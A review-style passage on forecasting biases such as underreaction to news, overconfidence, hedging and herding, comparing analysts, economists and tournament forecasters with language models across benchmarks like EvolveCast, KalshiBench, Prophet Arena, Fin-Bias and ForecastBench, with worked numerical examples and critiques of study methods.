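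Merrill and colleagues also found that the problem disappeared when they scored the same forecasts on yes-or-no questions about a single threshold. Suppose weekly cases have gone from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, and two forecasters both give an 80% chance of more than 1,000 cases four weeks from now. One puts the 95th percentile at 3,000 and the other at 12,800, the result of four more doublings. If the count is 1,500, both get a Brier score of 0.04, so a tournament with only that yes-or-no question cannot detect the second forecaster's extrapolation.

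## Reacting too little to news

Company analysts and panels of economists often revise their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough, so their next revision tends to go the same way. Forecasters who extrapolate make the opposite mistake and revise too far after each new figure.

### Analysts, economists and their averages

Jeffery Abarbanell and Victor Bernard reported in 1992 that analysts underreact to companies' latest earnings. Suppose a company's quarterly earnings jump and, based on past experience, analysts should add 10 cents to their forecast for the next quarter. If they add only 6 cents, actual earnings will exceed their forecast by 4 cents on average, an error in the same direction as the news. Share prices also drift in the direction of an earnings surprise for weeks afterward. Abarbanell and Bernard calculated that the analysts' underreaction was at most about half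 as large as needed to explain that drift.

Whether analysts underreact or overreact to news depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, matched earnings forecasts to the text of more than 1.1 million analyst reports. Ke predicted each forecast revision from the report's text, then regressed the analyst's error on that predicted revision. This method filters out much of the random noise that can look like overreaction. In short-term forecasts, analysts underreacted to news on five of six topics. In long-term forecasts, they overreacted to news about business operations, management and the economy, but hardly at all to news about profitability. Ke suggests that analysts react more to stories than to statistics, because the reports contained fewer numbers on the topics that drew the most overreaction.

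In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists' average forecast underreacts to news about most series. But when Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer regressed individual economists' forecast errors on their forecast revisions in a 2020 paper, they found overreaction for most series.

Both results can be true at once. In the earlier example, a panel expected 2% inflation when it would be 4%, and each panellist sensibly moved halfway towards a private signal. If each moves 70% of the way instead, someone with a signal of 5% overreacts by forecasting 4.1% when only 3.5% was justified. Yet the average forecast rises only to 3.4%, still 0.6 points too low.

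If *k* is the weight a signal deserves and *w* is the weight panellists give it, the two regressions have these slopes:

individual slope = *k*/*w* − 1

consensus slope = 1/*w* − 1

With *k* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.7, the individual slope is −0.29 and the consensus slope is +0.43. The average of many independent signals is almost exactly right and should get nearly full weight, but no panellist sees that average, so none can give it that weight.

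A consensus can also lag because some people don't update at all. If a third of forecasters stay at 2% and the rest move to 4%, the average is only 3.3%. According to *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026), forecasts of output underreact at first and overreact later, while forecasts of consumer prices overreact from the start.

The fairest comparison for one model is one person with the same information. A model that has all the panel's information would be underreacting if it stopped at 3.4%. If its slope were +0.43, it would match the consensus exactly, but it would have a bias that none of the panellists has.

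Studies that make the individual comparison have mixed results. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Qwen3-32B forecast the artificial series that Afrouzi and colleagues had given to people, and the slope was negative at all six levels of persistence, as it is for individuals. But in Zhang and colleagues' demand-forecasting task, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 made their largest errors by underreacting to lasting changes.

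### GPT-3.5 and the *Wall Street Journal*

Bybee made the best-known early claim that a language model underreacts to news, based on GPT-3.5's reading of *Wall Street Journal* headlines. The resulting index has no forecast errors of its own, so Bybee tested whether it predicted the economists' errors. Across 11 series, the index's correlation with those errors was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for the economists' own revisions, and only the index's correlation was statistically significant.

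The positive correlation means that when GPT-3.5 judged that the news pointed to higher outcomes, outcomes tended to be higher than the economists had forecast, so the headlines contained information that the economists had not fully used. A perfectly rational reader of the same headlines would have produced the same correlation, so the result is evidence that the economists underreacted but hardly any evidence that GPT-3.5 did. The match between the two is also loose, since the index and the economists' revisions had correlations of the same sign for only six of the 11 series.

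*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) cites a finding by Lopez-Lira and Tang that ChatGPT's scores for news headlines predict stock returns over the following days, especially after bad news and for small companies. This suggests that investors underreact to news, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT does.

Memorised outcomes could also produce Bybee's result. If GPT-3.5 answered "increase" because its training data showed that inflation later rose, its answers would predict the economists' errors even if the model had no skill at interpreting news. Bybee's two checks for memorisation make this unlikely, but Bybee did not repeat the underreaction test on articles published after the training data ended.

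Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on a shock that was not in its training data, which ended more than a year before UK inflation peaked in late 2022. They had the model answer a Bank of England survey in the role of various households. The prompt for February 2023 gave recent inflation as 17% for food and about 88% for energy, compared with averages of 2.4% and 4.2% from 1989 to September 2021. GPT-3.5's answers followed both the real survey and the official statistics at short horizons, and they were especially sensitive to food prices, as households' answers are. Its answers therefore did not stay at the low inflation rates of its training data once the prompt included new figures. Anesti and colleagues also found that it lacked a consistent model of inflation, so its answers may have moved too much or too little.

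### EvolveCast

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested updating more directly with EvolveCast, a benchmark of 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no Metaculus question and a news item. To find relevant news, they took forecasters' comments on each question, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the article that most resembled the comment. Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened, without news, and another as of the article's date, with the article's headline. They then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

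The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, and three were ordinary models from the same families. The best, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, matched the crowd's direction of change (up, down or still) 35% of the time, and the worst 22%. Random guessing would give 33%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but change their forecasts far too little.

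Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while any movement by the crowd counted as a change. The paper's example of good updating is a forecaster who goes from 60% to 65%, but a model can only stay at 6, which counts as no change, or jump to 7. If a model agreed perfectly with the crowd and rounded to the nearest ten points, a five-point shift would change its answer only about half the time, and a two-point shift only a fifth of the time.

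When the models had to name only the direction, the best of them, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, reached 49% agreement, up from 34% on the ten-point scale. The two larger reasoning models also chose "still" too often, which is the best sign of underreaction in the study.

The crowd also had more news to react to. Its shift reflects everything that happened between the question's opening and the article, while the model received only one headline. A model that responded perfectly to that headline could still seem to react too little. But missing news isn't the whole explanation. When the models received all the headlines collected up to that date, agreement on the ten-point scale fell from 35% to 32% for the best model.

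Another problem is how the benchmark converts the crowd's forecasts. If *P* is the crowd's probability for the outcome that eventually happened, the reference value is

*h* = 1 / (1 + (2*P*)^(−1.44)).

A crowd that is certain of the right outcome gets a value of only 0.73, and a move from 60% to 90% becomes a move from 57% to 70%. A model that copied the crowd's actual forecasts would therefore seem to overreact. The models give the probability of Yes, so on questions that resolved No, the formula as printed would reverse the direction of the crowd's shift unless Yuan and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere.

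Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that EvolveCast's main results don't compare how far the models and the crowd moved. They give the mean squared difference between the models' shifts and the crowd's, which was 0.023 for the best model, or typically about 15 points. That gap doesn't show that the models moved too little, because moving too far also produces a gap. If the crowd moves up by 5 points, a model that moves up by 20 is off by 15, while a model that doesn't move at all is off by only 5.

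Even a flawless version of this test would tell us little about the leading models, because updating seems to improve with model size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely models' updates agreed with Bayes' rule, which gives how far evidence should shift a probability. The correlation between that agreement and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906.

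### Newer and larger models

Jhang tested 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on everyday scenes. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. All 15 set-ups moved their probability estimates in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. For 13 of them, the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller when the prompt introduced the new fact with "Someone said that", which is consistent with discounting hearsay. Human annotators had marked only whether each fact should raise or lower the probability, so the results don't show whether a shift of 16 points is too small.

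*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their answers in a reasoning task. When given a fact that weakened a conclusion, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from yes to no only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right revised answer only 20% of the time. However, a yes-or-no answer is an even coarser measure than a ten-point scale, since a model whose probability falls from 95% to 60% may still answer yes. These results therefore don't show that the models' forecasts would move too little.

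Researchers can test for stubbornness without knowing the right answer. Rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) regressed the change in a model's belief on its starting belief. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. On forecasting questions, the average slope for six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, was 0.037 per step of reasoning. At that rate, a model that starts at 80% gains about one point more per step than a model that starts at 50%. But the models received no outside news while they reasoned, so the slope reflects a tendency for their reasoning to reinforce their first view.

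*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same kind of regression to models that did receive new data, in tasks where they searched for the best candidate over several rounds. The models seem to have replaced most of their initial beliefs at the first update, which is closer to overreaction than to underreaction.

Other experiments find errors that don't fit either label. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models from several families and years failed to update accurately when they answered without a reasoning mode. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models came close to following Bayes' rule by default, but that their conclusions wrongly depended on the order of the evidence.

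#### Three months of news

The closest test to real forecasting is FutureSim, which Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, built by replaying the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. Five models, all with training data from before that period, could search the articles published so far and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. GPT 5.5 started with the best forecasts and kept improving them, and ended with the right answer ranked first on 25% of the questions. (The questions had no list of options to choose from.)

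Some of the questions matched markets on Polymarket. GPT 5.5's forecasts for Nepal's next prime minister moved in the same direction as the market's, but later. Its forecasts for the winners of the Super Bowl and Portugal's runoff election moved before the market's. The lag in the Nepal forecasts may not be underreaction, since traders could use sources other than the archived news articles. A handful of markets is also too few to establish a general tendency to lag or lead the market.

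In FutureSim, some models reacted too little simply because they seldom revised their forecasts. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, until Goel and colleagues added instructions encouraging them to update. GLM 5.1 revised least often of the five and performed poorly. These models resemble the panellists who leave an old forecast in place. The regression of errors on revisions can miss this problem, because a model that leaves its forecast unchanged for a month and then updates on all the news at once can have a slope of zero. Researchers therefore also need to count how often a model revises.

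The hourly nowcasts that Zhao and colleagues collected would suit that regression because each model forecast the same figure many times, but five months of data contain few independent surprises. Any such test would also have to allow for hedging. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models with access to news and market prices mostly gave more cautious probabilities than the market. If a forecaster halves every probability's distance from 50%, a move from 60% to 80% becomes a move from 55% to 65%, which looks like underreaction.

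### Earnings forecasts after a company reports

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the task that Abarbanell and Bernard had studied in analysts. The model received 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 companies, along with the companies' financial statements. It picked the three most informative sentences, calculated three financial measures and forecast earnings per share a year ahead. The releases came from the year before and the year after the model's knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2023.

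GPT-4 Turbo preferred sentences that came early, were easy to read and contained guidance about the future. Earlier research had found similar preferences in human investors. GPT-4 Turbo also favoured long sentences, which people tend not to prefer. The comparison is indirect, because nobody asked people to choose sentences from the same releases. Human-like attention did not always improve the forecasts, which were less accurate when the model chose more negative sentences.

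The model's choice of financial measures overlapped with the figures that analysts forecast for the same company, typically on two out of three. Its forecasts were more accurate when the overlap was greater, with an average absolute error of 11.7% of the share price with no overlap and 6.1% with full overlap. Errors were also smaller for larger companies and those with more analysts, and the link between overlap and accuracy weakened when Li and colleagues controlled for these differences.

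The analysts were more accurate overall. GPT-4 Turbo's average error was larger than theirs by 3.3% of the share price before the cutoff and 3.8% after it, although the model beat them in more than a quarter of cases. When asked only whether earnings would rise or fall, it was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the analysts.

These absolute errors can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo underreacted to the releases. A researcher could test for this by checking whether the signed errors (outcome minus forecast) tend to be positive after good results and negative after bad ones. Running the same test on the analysts' forecasts would show whether the model and the analysts share the bias.

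Another study gives little sign that models revise too timidly. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read companies' quarterly filings and forecast the next quarter's earnings. In one version, the models were given the analysts' consensus from before the filing and stated how far to adjust it. Models that underreacted would have left most forecasts close to the consensus, but about 40% of the adjusted forecasts fell outside the range of the individual analysts' forecasts. Some of those ranges may be narrow, so some of the adjustments may have been small. The models' errors were smaller when they forecast earnings directly than when they adjusted the consensus.

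*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* cites a more direct finding by Anic and colleagues that ChatGPT's earnings forecasts overreact to news. If this holds for forecasts of the next few quarters, where analysts underreact, ChatGPT and the analysts err in opposite directions.

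## Overconfidence and hedging

How much news should change a forecast depends partly on how much the forecaster already knows, and people often misjudge how much they know. Psychologists call several of these misjudgements overconfidence, and a forecaster can make one without making the others.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (wrongly thinking you did better than other people) and overprecision (being too sure that your beliefs are accurate). On difficult tasks, people overestimate their own scores yet wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they do the reverse.

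Forecasters show overprecision when they give ranges that are too narrow or probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Hedging is the opposite of giving extreme probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented to show what each error looks like in data:

| What the forecaster states | Calibrated | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80% of my answers are right" | 80% are right | 65% are right | 90% are right |
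| 90% chance of an event | 90% happen | 75% happen | 97% happen |
| 10% chance of an event | 10% happen | 25% happen | 3% happen |
| 80% range for a quantity | 80% contain it | 50% contain it | 95% contain it |

A forecaster who hedges gives 90% to events that happen 97% of the time and 10% to events that happen 3% of the time. One who leans toward yes gives both groups too high a probability, so a researcher has to check low forecasts as well as high ones to tell the two biases apart.

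On a single yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives Yes a 90% chance is also 90% confident in the answer Yes, so overestimation and overprecision look the same. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, suggest separating them by asking for an estimated score on a whole test and how certain that estimate is. For example, a student who is convinced she failed an exam she passed is overprecise because she is too certain of her estimate, even though she underestimated her score.

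### Finance chiefs and tournament forecasters

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed US finance executives every quarter from 2001 to 2011. The executives' 80% ranges for the stock market's one-year return contained the actual return only 36% of the time, and even in the calmest quarters only 59% of the time.

The executives' ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns are roughly normal, a correctly centred 14.5-point range would contain the actual return about 34% of the time. The narrow ranges are therefore enough to explain the poor hit rate, even if the executives were not overoptimistic about the market.

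Tournament forecasters are far less overconfident than the executives. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and by only 1 point among people who had received training and worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the type of answer, since the tournament forecasters gave probabilities and the executives gave ranges.

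### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Five models answered 300 of them, all settled after the models' training data ended. Nel prompted the models for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. To calculate calibration error, Nel sorted the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and averaged the gap between that probability and how often the events happened.

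| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Published Brier score | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.339 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.347 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.433 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.346 | 0.297 |

Since 40% of the questions resolved Yes, a forecaster who always answered 40% would have a Brier score of 0.24. According to the published scores, only Claude did better.

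However, most of these scores are probably wrong. The prompt defined confidence as the chance that the answer was yes, but its instruction to be correct 70% of the time when 70% confident suggests confidence in the model's own answer. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it evidently reported confidence in its own answers. If it answered no with 96% confidence and was right, KalshiBench recorded a 96% forecast of yes and a squared error of 0.92 instead of 0.0016. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have done the same on some questions, and Claude on hardly any.

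The published averages allow a rough correction. Treating every number as the model's confidence in its own answer gives Brier scores of about 0.22 for Claude and DeepSeek, 0.24 for Kimi, 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Qwen. GPT-5.2 is then close to the 0.24 benchmark instead of far behind it. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning damages calibration loses most of its support, because it rests mainly on GPT-5.2's published scores.

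Average confidence and accuracy don't depend on this confusion, and they still show overconfidence. For four of the models, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 28% of the time. Claude's gap of 4.5 points is within the margin of error for 300 questions. Its calibration error of 0.120 is less serious than it looks, because with about 30 forecasts in each group, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.06 by chance.

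### Caution in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, the benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave 23 models the same news sources and current Kalshi prices. The main results cover 1,367 events settled before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 was statistically indistinguishable from the market's 0.187. GPT-5's calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market.

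In a closer look at 100 events, the models were again more cautious than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely came near certainty even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price. But the published comparison includes only contracts that resolved Yes, which makes caution look worse than it is.

Suppose the market prices 100 contracts at 90%, a model gives each of them 80%, and 80 resolve Yes. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the market looks better on the 80 contracts that resolved Yes, with a squared error of 0.01 on each against the model's 0.04. On each of the other 20, the market's error is 0.81 and the model's is 0.64. Over all 100, the model has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.17.

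Leaving out the contracts that resolved No also makes it hard to distinguish hedging from a lean towards no. Both would put a model below the market on likely events. On unlikely events, hedging would put it above the market and a lean towards no would put it below, but few unlikely events resolve Yes, so the remaining contracts include few of them. The models' low calibration errors suggest that their caution did little harm, and it may have corrected for some market prices that were too extreme.

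Changing the prompt can also turn overconfidence into hedging. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries and 464 Metaculus questions from 2024. When asked directly, the models were typically overconfident about events they considered likely. Qwen3-32B was close to certain about events that happened half the time. Forecasts below 10% were fairly well calibrated, so part of the problem may have been a bias toward yes.

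Lu also asked the models to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day it resolves. With this prompt, the two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The models were given the same news as before, so the change in prompt was enough to make them hedge.

### Ranges for quantities

Models much more consistently give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search a fixed collection of news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

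Ranges contained the answer more often when the prompt asked for a 90% range. When the prompt gave no confidence level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the answer only 68% of the time. In a version without search, more reasoning raised this share from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 but made little difference for GPT-5.1.

Some of the misses may have come from getting facts wrong rather than from underestimating how uncertain the future is. One sample question is about how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide by 2035, which they had settled in November 2024. A model that found the wrong figure or answered in the wrong units would miss even if it judged uncertainty well. Most models also did worst on questions with answers above 100,000, where mistakes about scale are easy to make.

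Two studies of estimates that aren't forecasts found larger shortfalls. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models' 95% ranges for population statistics contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that 99% ranges on rough estimation problems contained the answer 65% of the time. GPT-4o's 80% ranges for stock returns were also too narrow, though by less. By contrast, more capable models put the top of the range too high on the growth series that Merrill and colleagues tested.

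### People and models on the same problems

The gap in overconfidence between people and models depends on the task. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, on computer-generated yes-or-no reasoning problems that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People answered 66% correctly and expected about 70%. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% to 60%, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people.

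When people were completely sure of an answer, they were right 81% of the time, which made them roughly as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. When they gave themselves a 50% chance, as they did for more than a third of their answers, they were right 54% of the time. By contrast, a 10-point drop in confidence for GPT-4o and o1 came with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, so their confidence helped identify wrong answers but fell far too little.

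In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points. It rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Answers that the models gave with 80% to 90% confidence did not make people more accurate but still made them more overconfident.

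These were reasoning problems, and the models are now old. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that came closer to forecasting, because its tasks included predicting American football results and Academy Awards. Both the people and the four models tested tended to overestimate how well they would do.

#### Hard and easy questions

Language models can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. In one set, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and gave the probability that the guess was correct to within a certain number of years. On average, they gave 34.2% for guesses within one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

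People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. But a forecaster who gave the same confidence for every question would show it too. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this, with overconfidence that rose almost one for one with difficulty. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, whose average confidence on this task (53.5%) nearly matched their accuracy (54.2%). Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of GPT-4o and two other models was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Some models therefore err in the same direction as people but adjust their confidence less for difficulty.

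The psychologist Don Moore, who worked on several of these studies, has since compared people and models on guessing how others answered a survey. *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform, measures overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately. The platform invited people to submit predictions of the results by 30 November 2026, before their release.

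### Hedging and narrow ranges together

A model can hedge on yes-or-no questions and still give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the best forecast of next year's inflation is 3%, with a standard deviation of one point. The correct 80% range is then 1.7% to 4.3%, and the chance of inflation above 4% is about 16%. A model might give an 80% range of 2.5% to 3.5%, which would contain the outcome only 38% of the time, but also give a 25% chance of inflation above 4%. These two answers are inconsistent, because the range implies a chance of less than 1%.

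Tversky and Kahneman reported both overconfidence and hedging in people in 1974. One group named values for 24 quantities, choosing each value so that the truth would have a 10% chance of lying beyond it. The truth lay beyond these values 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. A second group saw the first group's typical values and judged how likely the truth was to lie beyond them. Their answers averaged 34%, but the truth lay beyond the values only 26% of the time, so this group hedged. Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a starting point. That point is their best guess when they set a range and near even odds when they judge a probability.

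The same explanation could apply to language models, but these studies don't test it, because they used different questions and often different models for probabilities and ranges. Epstein and colleagues propose instead that models behave as if they considered only the middle of the distribution. That would explain narrow ranges but not hedging, since ignoring unlikely values should make probabilities more extreme.

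Calling a model "overconfident" is therefore not very informative unless the type of answer and the difficulty of the questions are also given. If a model hedges on yes-or-no questions, its ranges for a company's sales may still be too narrow. The company can check whether the model's answers are consistent before any outcome is known by asking for an 80% range and then, in a separate prompt, for the chance that sales will exceed the top of that range. If the range leaves 10% at each end, the second answer should be 10%.

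## Herding and shared errors

Forecasters who are unsure of their own judgement often look at what others have predicted. Herding means giving one's own information too little weight because others have published a forecast. Agreement alone doesn't prove herding. If ten analysts all forecast earnings of $2 a share, they may have imitated one another by moving their numbers towards a consensus they could all see. They may have published in sequence, with later analysts discarding their own research because the earlier forecasts all agreed, which economists call an information cascade. Or they may never have looked at one another's forecasts and relied on the same company guidance.

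Since other people's forecasts can be informative, evidence of herding has to show that someone moved too far towards them.

### Why analysts agree

Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported in 2000 that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, even when their accuracy was the same, after bold forecasts. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew of these risks.

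Analysts' forecasts are also far closer to one another than to the outcome. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2018) examined forecasts for about 2,800 American, European and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. The typical error was three to ten times as large as the typical disagreement between analysts covering the same company. Guedj and Bouchaud argue that only copying can explain this, because rational analysts would disagree by about as much as they erred.

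Analysts' forecasts can be much closer to each other than to actual earnings without anyone copying anyone else. Each analyst publishes a best estimate, and best estimates can be close together even when the outcome is very uncertain. If all the analysts read the same accounts, private research shifts each forecast by about 5 cents, and unforeseeable events shift earnings by about 40 cents, then the errors will be about eight times as large as the disagreement.

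Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published a better test in 2006. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst privately expects $1.10. An analyst who herds might publish $1.05, so earnings will come in above the forecast more than half the time. One who exaggerates might publish $1.15, so earnings will come in above it less than half the time. They also tested forecasts below the consensus, where the pattern reverses, and averaged the two cases so that general optimism largely cancels out. They found that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus.

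The two findings about analysts are compatible. Hong et al. measured how far forecasts were from the consensus, while Bernhardt et al. tested whether forecasts were too far from it given what the analyst knew. An inexperienced analyst with little private information should stay close to the consensus anyway. Bernhardt et al.'s 2006 test would also work on a language model that is given the consensus before forecasting.

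### Showing a model what people think

In an early experiment reported in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd from a Metaculus tournament. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the models' updated forecasts.

The models were therefore right to move towards the crowd's forecast, but they didn't do it in the best way. This result doesn't show whether they moved too far, because a model that moves 10% of the way and one that moves 90% of the way can both do worse than one that always moves halfway. A model can also move the right distance on average but too far on some questions and not far enough on others.

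The best weight depends on how accurate each forecast is and how much their errors overlap. Let *M* be the model's mean squared error, *H* the crowd's, and *C* the average product of their errors. The weight on the crowd that minimises the squared error is

*w* = (*M* − *C*) / (*M* + *H* − 2*C*).

With *M* = 0.16, *H* = 0.12 and *C* = 0.10, the best combination gives the crowd 75% of the weight and has a Brier score of 0.115. A model that copied the crowd would score 0.12, which is only slightly worse. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated weights of this kind for a system that searches the news before forecasting. On actively traded prediction markets, the best combination gave the system's forecast about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either the system or the market alone. On ForecastBench's questions, adding the market price did not make the system's forecasts more accurate.

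#### Analysts' ratings, real and false

In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested whether models follow a single analyst's opinion. They collected 8,868 analysts' reports on individual companies, each of which opens with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Models gave their own rating after reading the original report, the report without its opening sentence, or the report with a false rating in that sentence. The table shows seven of the models.

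| Model | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Agreed with analyst, rating removed | Agreed with false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.1% | 91.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.3% | 84.4% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

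(Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and Zhao list the two OpenAI models as GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1.)

Showing the rating raised agreement for every model tested, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Agreement was also high without the rating, but this doesn't show that the models reached the same view independently. Analysts write their reports to support their ratings, so the text still reflects the analyst's view after the first sentence is removed. Also, 72% of the ratings were bullish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would have agreed 72% of the time.

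The false ratings are better evidence of imitation because they contradict the rest of the report. When given no rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on about 13% of reports, so it would have matched a false rating by coincidence on at most that many. It matched 34% of the false ratings, which means they changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports. Gemma-7B matched only 11.5%, which could be coincidence.

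Even the real ratings had almost no value as forecasts of share returns. Hu and Zhao used later returns to label 30% of the cases bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. The analysts were right 33% of the time, about the same as if they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-5's own reading of the reports was no better than the analysts' ratings, so following them hardly reduced its accuracy, which was 33.0% with the rating and 33.6% without it. When Hu and Zhao also removed every sentence containing strongly opinionated words, the best model was still right only 37.7% of the time.

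### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's market questions allow a test of imitation on real forecasts, because entrants can see a market price from ten days before the deadline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several models copied that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

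Few entrants copied so closely. Of the 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus checked, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine had one above 0.99. Some of this resemblance may not be copying, because about half of the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would also give similar answers.

If a model has no information beyond the market price, copying the price is the best it can do, and it isn't herding. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measured how much information language models' forecasts add to the price. It predicted outcomes first from the price alone, then from the price and a model's forecast together. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026, adding the forecast typically raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about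 0.1%, and newer models did no better than older ones. For superforecasters the figure was about 9%.

The human figure comes from a single round with 23 superforecasters and 56 questions, and Vaticinus Research builds its own forecasting systems, but the contrast with the models is large. If the models had useful information of their own and dropped it on seeing the price, their forecasts should have added less to the price when it was in the prompt. They didn't, because they added almost nothing even when it was left out. Systems that do their own research seemed to add somewhat more, which fits the result in *AIA Forecaster*, although Vaticinus Research calls this evidence fragile.

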